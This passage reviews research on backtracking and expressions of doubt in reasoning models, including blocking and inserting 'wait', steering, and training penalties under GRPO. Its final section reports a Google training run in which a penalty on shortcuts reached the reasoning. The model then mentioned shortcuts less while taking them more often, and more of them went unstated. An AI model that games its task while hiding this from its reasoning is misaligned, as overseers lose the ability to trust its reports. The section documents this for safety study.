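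### Failures that resist another try

In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) tried to separate unlucky failures from persistent ones. They examined 1,423 cases in which a small model had failed a problem in mathematics, science or code at least once, and compared trying again with four interventions. One intervention made the model's choices more random at a critical token, and the other three mixed its token scores with those of an earlier version of the model.

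Retrying was enough in 43% of the cases, and nothing worked in 20%. In the remaining 37%, a retry succeeded at most half the time and at least one intervention did better by five points or more. The 37% figure may be somewhat inflated, since the best of four interventions will sometimes beat a retry by luck.

The researchers predicted the type of failure from the token probabilities in failed attempts, without using their wording. Trying again rescued 39.6% in one group of problems defined by these probabilities and 65.1% in another. This fits the idea that failed attempts that read alike can differ in how recoverable they are. However, the probability measures are averaged over the failed attempts at each problem, so the groups contain different problems, and differences in difficulty may explain much of the gap.

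A model can also notice that something is wrong and still fail to fix it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for words. When a model explicitly noticed a conflict between the clues and its answer, it failed to make an effective revision in 32.7% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the model.

Guo and colleagues then had models continue from the point where they had noticed the conflict, with the earlier reasoning either kept or removed. Without it, models were significantly less likely to keep the wrong answer, but they gave the right answer only modestly more often. The first result supports Feng and colleagues' claim that rejected text holds a model back. The modest gain suggests that many of these attempts would have failed anyway, because the model couldn't find the right answer even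 with the earlier reasoning removed.

### Continuing compared with starting again

If a bad state is the problem, abandoning the attempt might work better than repairing it. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut compared continuing an attempt with restarting it for the same total number of tokens, using Gemma-4 and Ministral-3 on 89 competition problems. He cut each trace at several points and ran four continuations from each, with B = 1,024 further tokens of reasoning. The advantage of keeping the first t tokens is

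advantage(t) = P(correct | continue for B tokens) − P(correct | restart with t + B tokens).

A continuation from token 4,096, for example, is compared with a fresh attempt of 5,120 tokens. Without this control, the point where continuations begin to succeed can look like a breakthrough when the remaining work has only become short enough to fit the limit. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model passed Bulut's test for a prefix more valuable than a restart. To pass, continuations had to succeed at least 75% of the time and beat a restart by 50 percentage points, on a problem that a restart of 4,096 tokens could not solve.

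Bulut compared continuing with restarting on 13 traces by Ministral-3, which he had selected because continuations from the last point tested already succeeded in at least six of eight tries. In the nine cases with exactly matched budgets, continuing did better every time, by a median of 31 points. Matching the other four would have required restarts of 9,216 tokens, which he didn't run. Compared with restarts of 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two of the four and equally well in the other two.

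How the traces were selected largely determines what the nine cases can show. A prefix is worth keeping if the model nearly always succeeds from it, but one with a serious uncorrected mistake would rarely have qualified. The continuations used to select a trace also count towards its success rate, so some of the 31 points may be luck. Even for these traces, the largest restart reached a 75% success rate in 11 of 13 cases, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and rarely determined whether the model solved the problem.

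How much the path matters also depends on the model. Among problems that weren't solved almost immediately, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, so it seems that many of its failures came from running out of tokens. Gemma-4 solved 10% to 12% whatever the limit. It seems to have failed because the problems were too hard for it, in which case a different path would seldom have helped.

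Bulut's experiment compares keeping the whole prefix with discarding it, so it can't separate the effect of a backtrack from that of the reasoning around it. But it identifies points where a backtrack could change the outcome. Bulut ran four more continuations at 148 points where one to three of the first four had succeeded. At 55 of these points, the combined result was still three to five successes out of eight. An attempt at such a point could still succeed or fail, so these would be good places to compare continuations that backtrack with continuations that carry on.

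## Why experiments that suppress or insert the behaviours disagree

Waiting for a model to backtrack by chance takes many runs, so most experimenters force or prevent the behaviour by blocking words, inserting text or steering the model's internal state.

Blocking makes chosen words almost impossible. Researchers lower the scores from which the model computes the probabilities of words such as "wait", so far that it hardly ever picks them. If the blocked words together had probability b, every other token becomes more likely by the same factor:

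P(token, after blocking) = P(token) / (1 − b)

Insertion adds text to the trace, usually the word "Wait", and lets the model continue. Steering shifts the model's internal state along a direction that researchers associate with the behaviour, without editing the text.

Blocking a behaviour disturbs a trace more when b is higher. Where b is 20%, the model writes something it would have written 80% of the time anyway. But in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the 100 attempts in which a small DeepSeek distillation wrote "wait" most often, and found that the word's average probability where it appeared was 0.88. Blocking it there leaves only continuations with a combined probability of 12%, and makes each about eight times as likely. The model must then continue from text it would rarely have written, and may do worse for that reason alone. Inserting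 "wait" where the model was unlikely to write it creates the same problem. Branching from the same text avoids this problem because the model writes both kinds of continuation unprompted.

### Two blocking experiments that conflict

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* provides the best-known evidence that models can do without these words. The researchers listed 17 frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, including "wait", "maybe" and "verify", as well as common words such as "but", "now" and "any". They blocked every token that contained one of these words, apart from accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". In three models trained by reinforcement learning, traces on competition problems became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy rose about as often as it fell.

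Kim and colleagues blocked their nine doubt words in two distilled models, which are trained to imitate the traces of a stronger model, and accuracy fell by about 10%. Ding and colleagues blocked words in a much smaller distilled model and found little change.

| Models | Words blocked | Token limit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Qwen3-32B | 17 | 32,768 | −2.2 to +6.0 points |
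| Distilled Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 14B), AIME 2025 | 17 | 32,768 | Loss of more than 12 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (14B and 32B) | 9 | Not stated | Loss of about 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 8 | 8,192 | −1.7 to +1.8 points |

Chance could hide a real loss in any single comparison from the first row. For example, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 71.3%, a difference of three attempts out of 150, and a sample of that size could miss a true change of several points. But across all nine combinations of model and competition, accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points. A ten-point loss in these three models is therefore very unlikely, so the conflict with Kim and colleagues is real.

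The number of blocked words can't explain the difference, since blocking the shorter list did more damage. The two lists share only five words. Kim and colleagues' list also has "perhaps", "might", "seems" and "actually", and a model may need words like "perhaps" to try out an assumption without stating it as fact. To test this, someone would have to swap the lists and keep the models the same.

Training is a better explanation. With the same 17 words blocked, the distilled Qwen3 models did about as well as Qwen3-32B on the easiest competition, AMC 2023, but lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they learned to imitate, so blocking the words that maintain that structure stops them from checking their work properly. Size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because although these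 models were smaller than Qwen3-32B, Kim and colleagues saw a loss in a distilled model with 32 billion parameters. Blocking can also lower the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning. Kimi-VL, a reasoning model for images that the researchers also class as trained this way, lost 7.3 points on one visual benchmark when blocking cut its traces by 60%.

### Token limits

If distilled models need these words, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the last row should have scored noticeably lower too, but its average score changed only slightly. Ding and colleagues report a rise from 43.9% to 44.0%. A plain average of the six benchmark scores they list falls from 41.5% to 40.9%, with small losses on four benchmarks and small gains on two.

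The limit of 8,192 tokens probably explains why. On AIME 2024 this model's traces averaged 7,410 tokens, so many attempts must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. Blocking cut the average to 5,694, and the share of failures that Ding and colleagues attributed to excessive reflection and truncation fell from 86% to 37%. The attempts that now finished in time could have offset any harm from losing useful checks.

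A tight token limit can greatly reduce measured accuracy. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B about 4,000 tokens for each GPQA-Diamond question, and 96% of its attempts hit the limit. When they closed the reasoning at that point and made the model answer, accuracy rose by 56 points. The model had often done enough work to answer correctly but had reached the limit before giving its answer. Under such a limit, almost any change that makes a model finish sooner will look like an improvement in its reasoning.

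With a generous limit, a shorter trace can hurt accuracy because the model does less computation before it answers. *Mid-Think* (2026) varied how much Qwen3-14B reasoned on MATH-500. From the lowest setting to the highest, average output grew from 899 to 4,904 tokens, the total number of "waits" from 329 to 59,288, and accuracy from 86.3% to 94.4%. The "waits" may have improved accuracy, or they may only have accompanied longer working. Blocking experiments can't separate these explanations either, because blocking the words also shortens the trace. A fairer control would replace each blocked passage with ordinary working of the same length.

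### Checks that survive without the words

In one example from the 17-word experiment, Qwen3-32B solves a pair of equations. Without blocking, it repeatedly introduces another check or method and works through the same algebra five times. When words such as "wait" and "check" are blocked, it still makes the two checks that matter, rejecting an invalid root and testing its solution in both equations.

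So the experiment shows that these models can reason well without announcing their doubts, but not that they can do without self-checking. Kim and colleagues' models expressed doubt in other words, so the 10% loss may understate how much those models depend on doubt. It may also overstate this dependence, if part of the loss came from the unnatural text that blocking produces. To measure how much checking an experiment removed, researchers would need a judge to count the checks in both sets of traces, whatever their wording.

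Stopping the reasoning altogether can fail in the same way. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied methods that end a trace early by inserting the marker that normally closes it. One such method, DEER, inserts the marker once a trial answer looks confident enough. With DEER, QwQ-32B later wrote its own closing marker in 33.9% of attempts on average, a sign that it had kept reasoning inside what should have been the answer. Qwen3-14B did so in only 1.3%. When this happened to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on AIME 2024, the model typically wrote another 4,674 tokens, including 22 "waits", before closing its reasoning a second time. An experimenter who measured only the text before the inserted marker would have missed this and recorded a large cut in reflection.

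### Appending "wait"

The most common way of inserting doubt comes from *s1*, a 2025 paper on a model trained with 1,000 reasoning traces. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software appends "Wait" to make it continue, several times if necessary. This method, called budget forcing, can lead the model to double-check its answer.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tested budget forcing in different model families and found that it helped in some cases but not in others. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports that accuracy first rises and then falls as researchers add thinking. The paper attributes this to extra thinking making a model's answers more variable.

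A simple model shows how variability alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model's numerical answers follow a bell curve centred at a distance d from the right answer, with standard deviation σ. The density at the right answer is proportional to

(1/σ) × exp(−d² / 2σ²),

which is highest when σ = d. If the answers start out tightly clustered around a wrong value, spreading them out makes the right one more common until σ reaches d, and less common after that. Accuracy rises and falls although the model never gets any better at finding its mistakes. An early gain from "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model has checked anything.

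*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) went much further and forced distilled DeepSeek models to resume up to 20 times, within a limit of 32,000 tokens. The average trace grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy steadily declined. In almost every case, the models did worse than when left alone. The paper's explanation is that the extra tokens often overwrite useful partial work.

Whether "wait" helps also depends on why the model stopped. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions. After further training, the model often stopped too soon. Appending "Wait" to short or incomplete answers raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 71.7% after one kind of further training, but only from 22.5% to 26.1% after another. In nearly all the models without this fault, the same treatment lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points.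 If those models were usually right when they stopped, this fits the break-even rule for checking.

A model that stops early may also lack the reasoning it would need to continue. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. When they then raised the limit to 64,000, the model still used only about 5,000 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 27,000 for the original model, and its accuracy was 30 points lower. The researchers then deleted its answers and appended "Wait" up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, this made no difference on AIME and added 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on a coding benchmark. With the 4,000-token limit, it lowered accuracy on AIME by 36 points, presumably because many attempts no longer finished. Experiments that insert "Wait" into the same model on the same problems can therefore disagree only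 because their token limits differ.

### Where the "wait" goes

A "wait" inserted at the end of a trace differs from most of those a model writes itself. Hwang and colleagues cut traces at many points and measured how probable the right answer was at each cut. In traces that reached the right answer, its probability usually jumped at one point instead of rising gradually. A "wait" before the jump tended to open a new line of thought or revise the current one, while a "wait" after it tended to recheck a decision the model had already made. These findings are only observational, but they suggest why the insertion experiments disagree. Budget forcing adds "wait" when the model is trying to stop, so it mostly adds the kind that rechecks a decision. Kim and colleagues instead inserted doubt phrases into the middle of failed attempts.

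Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the effect of ordinary further reasoning, with nothing inserted. They took 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, regardless of how the attempt later ended, and ran four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, but at the 12 points where the original attempt had gone on to fail, only 47.9% of continuations kept it. The average describes almost none of the cases, because continuing was harmless at most points and very risky at a few.

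Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy often seems to fall as traces grow longer. At each length, researchers typically ask what share of the attempts still running would answer correctly. Easy problems drop out early, so the remaining attempts increasingly come from hard ones. The change in accuracy between two lengths is the sum of two parts:

change = improvement in the attempts that continue + effect of other attempts dropping out

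Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished attempts of a 7-billion-parameter model fell by 4.4 points. The attempts that continued improved by 20.0 points, but accuracy fell by 24.4 points because other attempts left the group. The same two effects in the smaller model were +8.5 and −16.8 points. Reasoning that a model continues on its own can therefore be useful at lengths where the raw accuracy curve suggests harm, even if forcing the model to resume after it has finished is not.

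Inserting a word can also make the model more likely to repeat it. Ding and colleagues put a single "wait" into 100 traces that had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. That probability must have been very low initially, so the model may still have written few extra "waits". But an experimenter who inserts one "wait" can't assume that the trace will contain only one.

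### The last written answer

Zhou and colleagues also inserted a "wait" meant to mislead the model at 90 points where it had the right answer. In the added sentence, the model appeared to admit an error and named a wrong answer as the correct one. When they made the model answer at once, it was right 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When they let it keep reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false admission, a difference that could be due to chance.

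The insertion made the immediate answers much worse but had almost no effect on the final ones. The immediate answers may largely reflect copying, because the planted answer was the last one in the text.

Many researchers judge the importance of a reasoning step by corrupting it, giving the altered trace back to the model and measuring how far accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this method can mislead. In the school mathematics problems these researchers often use, the worked solution ends with a line that states the answer. Corrupting the last third of such solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 points, but by only 4 points when Garcia first removed the line with the answer. The first result alone would have suggested that the final steps matter most.

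In another test, Garcia left all the reasoning correct and changed only the stated answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters then got almost nothing right, because they repeated the wrong answer. The effect was much weaker in larger models. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1%.

Garcia's models read solutions they had not written, so the results don't show that a model's own reasoning has no effect on its answer as it writes. When he probed models during writing, the final answer was fixed early in fewer than 5% of cases. The test relies on immediate answers, which is a particular problem for experiments on self-checking because checks often restate the answer. A check that ends in "so x is 4" may seem important only because it repeats the 4, and an earlier calculation may seem to have no effect because a later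 line already gives the result. Zhao and colleagues' score for individual steps also relies on immediate answers, so it could be distorted in the same way.

Garcia recommends testing whether the model can answer without the reasoning, recording where the answer appears in the text, and corrupting every part of the solution instead of only one. In experiments on doubt, it is at least as important to let the model finish its reasoning.

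### Steering

Steering avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a particular word. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a model without reasoning training. Adding it to the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made that model backtrack, but adding it to the original did not. Reasoning training therefore seems to have given an existing direction a new use. The experiment is good evidence about what produces backtracking, but it does not show whether the extra backtracking makes answers better or worse.

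A direction that promotes "wait" may promote several behaviours at once. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, the features linked to "wait" produced different kinds of reasoning, including restarting from the beginning, recalling earlier knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. If steering along such features changed accuracy, it would be hard to tell which behaviour was responsible. The change could also come from some other effect on the internal state, since steering affects everything the model computes from that point. Yuan and colleagues' steering experiment has the same weakness.

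Koh and colleagues made a narrower internal change and did measure accuracy. To stop models from continuing to reason after an inserted closing marker, they increased later tokens' attention to the marker by adding a constant to the relevant attention scores. This greatly reduced the continued reasoning in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation.

On MATH-500, the model had originally gone on reasoning in 99 of 500 attempts. In these, the change lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%, or 12 fewer right answers. In the other 401, it raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.5%, or 13 more, so the total rose by one. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but the loss in the first group suggests that much of the reasoning the researchers suppressed was useful.

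## What penalizing the behaviours in training does

Unlike blocking a word or appending "wait", which changes a single attempt, training changes how a model works on every later question. A developer who wrongly blames backtracking for errors can therefore train the model to avoid it.

Developers can discourage a behaviour in three ways. In reinforcement learning, they can subtract a penalty from the reward for a right answer. In fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example traces, they can leave out traces that contain the behaviour. They can also train a second model to score each step of a trace and add its scores to the reward. The link between backtracking and earlier mistakes can skew some of these methods more easily than others.

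### What outcome reward compares

Rewarding only right answers might seem to punish backtracking, since attempts that contain it fail more often. On average it doesn't. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the model takes action a in state s, where an action can be a single token or a longer move such as a backtrack. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of a right answer after that action, and V(s) the chance averaged over everything the model might do in s. The policy-gradient identity gives the direction in which training moves the model to raise its expected reward J:

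∇J = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ]

The sum runs over the steps of an attempt, and at each step the last factor compares one action with the average action from the same state. An earlier mistake lowers Q and V alike, so this factor can't penalize an action merely because it tends to follow mistakes.

In the 200 attempts at one question, backtracking raised the success rate from 10% to 40% after an early slip and made no difference in clean attempts. After a slip, V is 0.34, so backtracking scores 0.40 − 0.34 = +0.06 and carrying on scores 0.10 − 0.34 = −0.24. Training therefore makes backtracking more likely after a slip. In clean attempts, both choices score zero.

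GRPO has no estimate of V and instead subtracts the average reward of all the attempts at the question, which is 0.62 here. Backtracking after a slip then scores −0.22 on average, and carrying on scores −0.52. Both scores are negative, but raising the probability of one option lowers that of the other, so only the gap between them matters, and it is still 0.30. A developer who saw that backtracking attempts had mostly negative scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that training was discouraging backtracking.

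Backtracking can still become rarer for an innocent reason. If training cuts the share of attempts with a slip from 50% to 25% and changes nothing else, the share with backtracking falls from 45% to 27.5%. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that a reader can identify from the text alone, it is

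change in average trait level = Cov(ω, trait),

where ω is an attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it went with better outputs and less common when it went with worse ones. A fall in hedging during training is therefore weak evidence that hedging was harmful.

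The identity describes an average over unlimited attempts, and real training differs from this in several ways. In a group of 16 attempts from the example, only one or two would contain a slip without a backtrack, so any single comparison is very noisy.

The original GRPO's division by length also brings back some of the confounding, because whether training favours a behaviour with no effect then depends on whether the attempt already contains a slip. Suppose a backtrack has no effect on success but doubles an attempt from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. After a slip, the average score is negative and the longer attempt receives half the penalty per token, so training favours the backtrack. In a clean attempt, the average score is positive and the longer attempt receives half the credit per token, so training discourages the backtrack.

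Clipping does less damage, but the model learns rare, useful behaviours more slowly. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, before the model produces new attempts. In that time, the probability of a useful "wait" can rise from 1% to about 1.2%.

Experiments broadly fit the theory. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained models with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with no penalty for doubt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B came to use slightly more doubt words, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.7% to 56.0%. Qwen3-8B started with more doubt words, came to use fewer, and stayed about as accurate. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B started with few doubt words and soon used many more. The counts don't show whether the doubts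 that disappeared were the useless ones.

### How large a penalty can be

Suppose a developer subtracts λ from the reward of every attempt that backtracks. Backtracking then increases the expected reward only where it raises the chance of success by more than λ. In the example, it raises that chance by 0.30 after a slip and not at all in a clean attempt. With any penalty below 0.30, training can remove the ten useless backtracks and keep the 80 useful ones, so the success rate stays at 62%. With a larger penalty, the model gets the most reward by never backtracking, and its success rate falls to 50%.

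This assumes that the model can detect its slips. If it couldn't, a backtrack would gain only 0.15 on average, because half of the attempts contain a slip. A penalty of 0.20 would then eliminate all backtracking, including the useful kind. More generally, if the probability of a slip is q given the model's information, backtracking has a net benefit when 0.30 × q is greater than λ.

Real models seem to be nearer the bad end of this range. Kim and colleagues found in their earlier paper on uncertainty that only 24.4% of doubts without a visible trigger followed a wrong path. If each of those gained 0.30 and false alarms did no harm, the average gain per doubt would be about 0.07. A penalty of 0.10 would therefore suppress these doubts altogether, even though it is below the limit of 0.30, unless the model learned to tell the good ones from the rest.

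GRPO can also make a small penalty much larger than the developer intended, because it usually divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are right and half of them backtrack. With a penalty of 0.01, the rewards are 1 and 0.99, and after the division the scores are +1 and −1. A penalty of 0.20 would give the same scores. This does little damage on questions the model always solves, but the same thing happens when all 16 attempts are wrong, so training pushes hard against backtracking on problems where the model needs another approach.

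### Filtered examples and step scores

Fine-tuning only on attempts that reached the right answer also compares actions from the same state. In the example, 34 attempts succeeded despite a slip, and 32 of them backtracked. A model that imitated these would backtrack after 94% of slips instead of 80%.

A rule that also excludes traces with backtracking leaves 83 successful attempts, 81 of them clean. The model sees almost no examples of what to do after a slip, and none of backtracking. Applying the filter doesn't require assuming that backtracking causes failure, but a developer who chose it because the two are correlated would already have mistaken correlation for causation.

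Filtering may also fail to remove the behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied other traits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date. Dropping certain prompts from the training data didn't remove this confusion, but having a different model write the responses to those prompts did. If hedging behaves the same way, a developer would have to replace the hedged traces, and the replacements would differ in more than their hedging.

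The risk of confounding is greatest when a model scores the steps. Developers can train such a scorer by labelling every step with the final result of its attempt. If the scorer detects slips, it will score backtracking after a slip higher than carrying on. Otherwise, it will learn the overall success rates and score backtracking lower. The scorer does better if its labels record how each step changed the chance of success, which developers can estimate by running continuations from before and after the step. The table shows the average scores in the example.

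| Scorer | Backtracking | No backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes slips, trained on final results (scores after a slip) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Can't recognize slips, trained on final results | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Can't recognize slips, trained on changes in the chance of success | +0.05 | −0.04 |

### Fine-tuning on traces without doubt

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns only from confident traces. They told five models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, kept each model's traces for 800 problems it got right, and fine-tuned it on those traces. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

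| Model | Before | After | Right answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | from 4 to 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | from 5 to 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | from 5 to 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | from 15 to 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | from 24 to 13 |

With one attempt at each of 30 problems, chance could easily explain the first model's loss, but not the last model's, which is much too large.

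The new traces probably differed from natural ones in more than their lack of doubt, although Kim and colleagues state that this was the only difference. A model instructed not to express doubt probably also checks less, tries fewer approaches and writes less. The problems it solves this way may also be easier than average. Any of these differences could have lowered accuracy after training.

The damage could also come from brief fine-tuning of any kind. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that models often do worse early in fine-tuning on long traces, then recover and improve. But a partial control in Kim and colleagues' self-distillation paper counts against this explanation. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 800 of its own ordinary traces, including the expressions of doubt. Its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to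 51.0% on AIME 2024 and rose from 37.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2025.

They also fine-tuned the model on 800 traces it had written with the correct solution in its prompt, and accuracy dropped to 20.2% and 12.7%. These traces contained much less doubt but were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000. On a separate set of 100 problems, showing the model the full solution reduced the average number of doubt words from 182.5 to 8.8 and the average length from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, so doubt words fell from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens. A model that imitates such traces learns to leave out most of its working, and perhaps to take steps that make sense only to someone who has seen the answer.

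Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 solutions by a reasoning model. Training on the full traces raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 66.0%, while training on only the step-by-step summaries and answers raised it to 17.0%. The reasoning was responsible for nearly all of the gain, but it contained calculations and abandoned approaches as well as doubt.

Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that training on confident traces can badly damage a reasoning model, but much weaker evidence that the missing doubt caused the damage. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same traces, with only the words of doubt deleted from one set.

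### Learning from a teacher that knows the answer

Self-distillation can suppress expressions of doubt even when nobody intends it to. In this method, two copies of a model get the same problem, but only the teacher copy has the correct solution in its prompt. The student copy writes an attempt, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. Because the teacher already has the solution, it assigns little probability to words that express hesitation. Kim and colleagues found that the disagreement between the two copies was above average for every doubt word they tested, and 6.8 times the average for one form of "Hmm".

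The effect on accuracy depended on how familiar the test problems were. Earlier work found that self-distillation made models more accurate and more concise in chemistry, tool use and coding. But the chemistry questions came in only six types, which appeared in both the training and the test data, and the coding test reused the same 131 problems the model had trained on. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues trained on thousands of varied problems and tested on competitions the model hadn't seen. Self-distillation reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on the easier AMC 2023, whereas ordinary GRPO improved both scores.

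Another experiment varied the number of training problems from one to 512, using Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems. On unseen competition problems it did worse than the untrained model, and the drop was largest with the smallest training set. A developer who tests a penalty only on problems like those used in training could therefore see shorter answers and higher scores while the model gets worse at other kinds of problems.

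Self-distillation also changes much more than doubt, so Kim and colleagues tested a direct penalty. During GRPO training of the DeepSeek model, they changed the score A of every token that belonged to one of ten doubt words:

new score = min(A, −0.5)

Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is better evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, since the outcome reward otherwise stayed the same. But the rule is close to a ban. Even a doubt that corrects an attempt scores −0.5, so the model can't learn to keep the useful ones. The result doesn't show that a small deduction from the reward would do the same harm.

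### Penalties on length

The case for penalties rests mainly on methods that shorten traces in general. Kim and colleagues list several that aim to preserve accuracy. One cuts tokens on MATH-500 by 57% to 59%, and another by 30% to 60%. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* penalizes reflection words more directly.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, provide a useful comparison because they trained the same models with several rewards. Plain GRPO rewarded only right answers. ALP and DAST adjust their treatment of length to each question's difficulty. The researchers' own method, CARE, sorts 16 attempts at a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If the shorter half did better, it penalizes length on that question. If the longer half did better, it rewards length, and if they tied, it does neither. The reward is

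r = y + d × L / L_max,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is −1, 0 or +1, L is the attempt's length and L_max is the training limit of 6,144 tokens. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of competition problems.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens |
| GRPO | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens |
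| ALP | 42.3%, 9,862 tokens | 54.9%, 7,389 tokens | 58.8%, 8,292 tokens |
| DAST | 38.6%, 11,938 tokens | 44.1%, 11,811 tokens | 57.0%, 9,350 tokens |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

CARE made every model more accurate with 30% to 38% fewer tokens, so models probably don't need all of their checks and doubts. However, plain GRPO achieved at least about three quarters of the saving without a length term. Its token limit during training may have acted as a length penalty, since an attempt that runs out of tokens before answering rarely earns a reward.

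The accuracy gains may also be smaller than they look. He and colleagues stopped every test attempt at 16,384 tokens, and untrained Qwen3-8B got only 45.7% on AIME 2025, compared with about 71% in *First Try Matters*. The limit probably cut off many attempts by the untrained models, so some of the improvement may come from the trained models finishing in time. A test with a generous limit would show whether the trained models had lost any ability.

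Adjusting for question difficulty didn't always help. ALP roughly matched GRPO, but DAST lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 8.6 points and lengthened its responses. He et al. found that length mattered most on questions a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and made little difference on very easy or very hard ones. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked when responses were close to the average length of the model's correct answers.

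Such an adjustment also doesn't account for earlier mistakes. In the 200-attempt example, if backtracking made attempts longer, the longer half would be less accurate and CARE would penalize length, even though the extra text was correcting some of the attempts. The penalty is 0.16 per extra 1,000 tokens, which limits the harm, since a backtrack that gains 0.30 remains worthwhile until it adds about 1,800 tokens.

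The direction of CARE's adjustment is also uncertain. When He and colleagues recomputed the adjustment from eight of the 16 attempts, its direction matched the original only about 74% of the time on questions where the original adjustment was not zero. Such errors may partly cancel out over many questions.

A plain length penalty at first shortened Qwen3-4B's responses without reducing accuracy, but with further training they grew longer again, mainly because the wrong ones did. He et al. suspect that the continued penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution.

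### Losing the warning

Penalizing hedging can do harm even if accuracy stays the same, because it may remove a warning that the answer could be wrong. Developers who track only accuracy and length wouldn't notice the loss.

Google saw something similar happen with shortcuts, where a model finds a way to score well without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an announcement from October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and contributed to no released model. Over its course, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose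 by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

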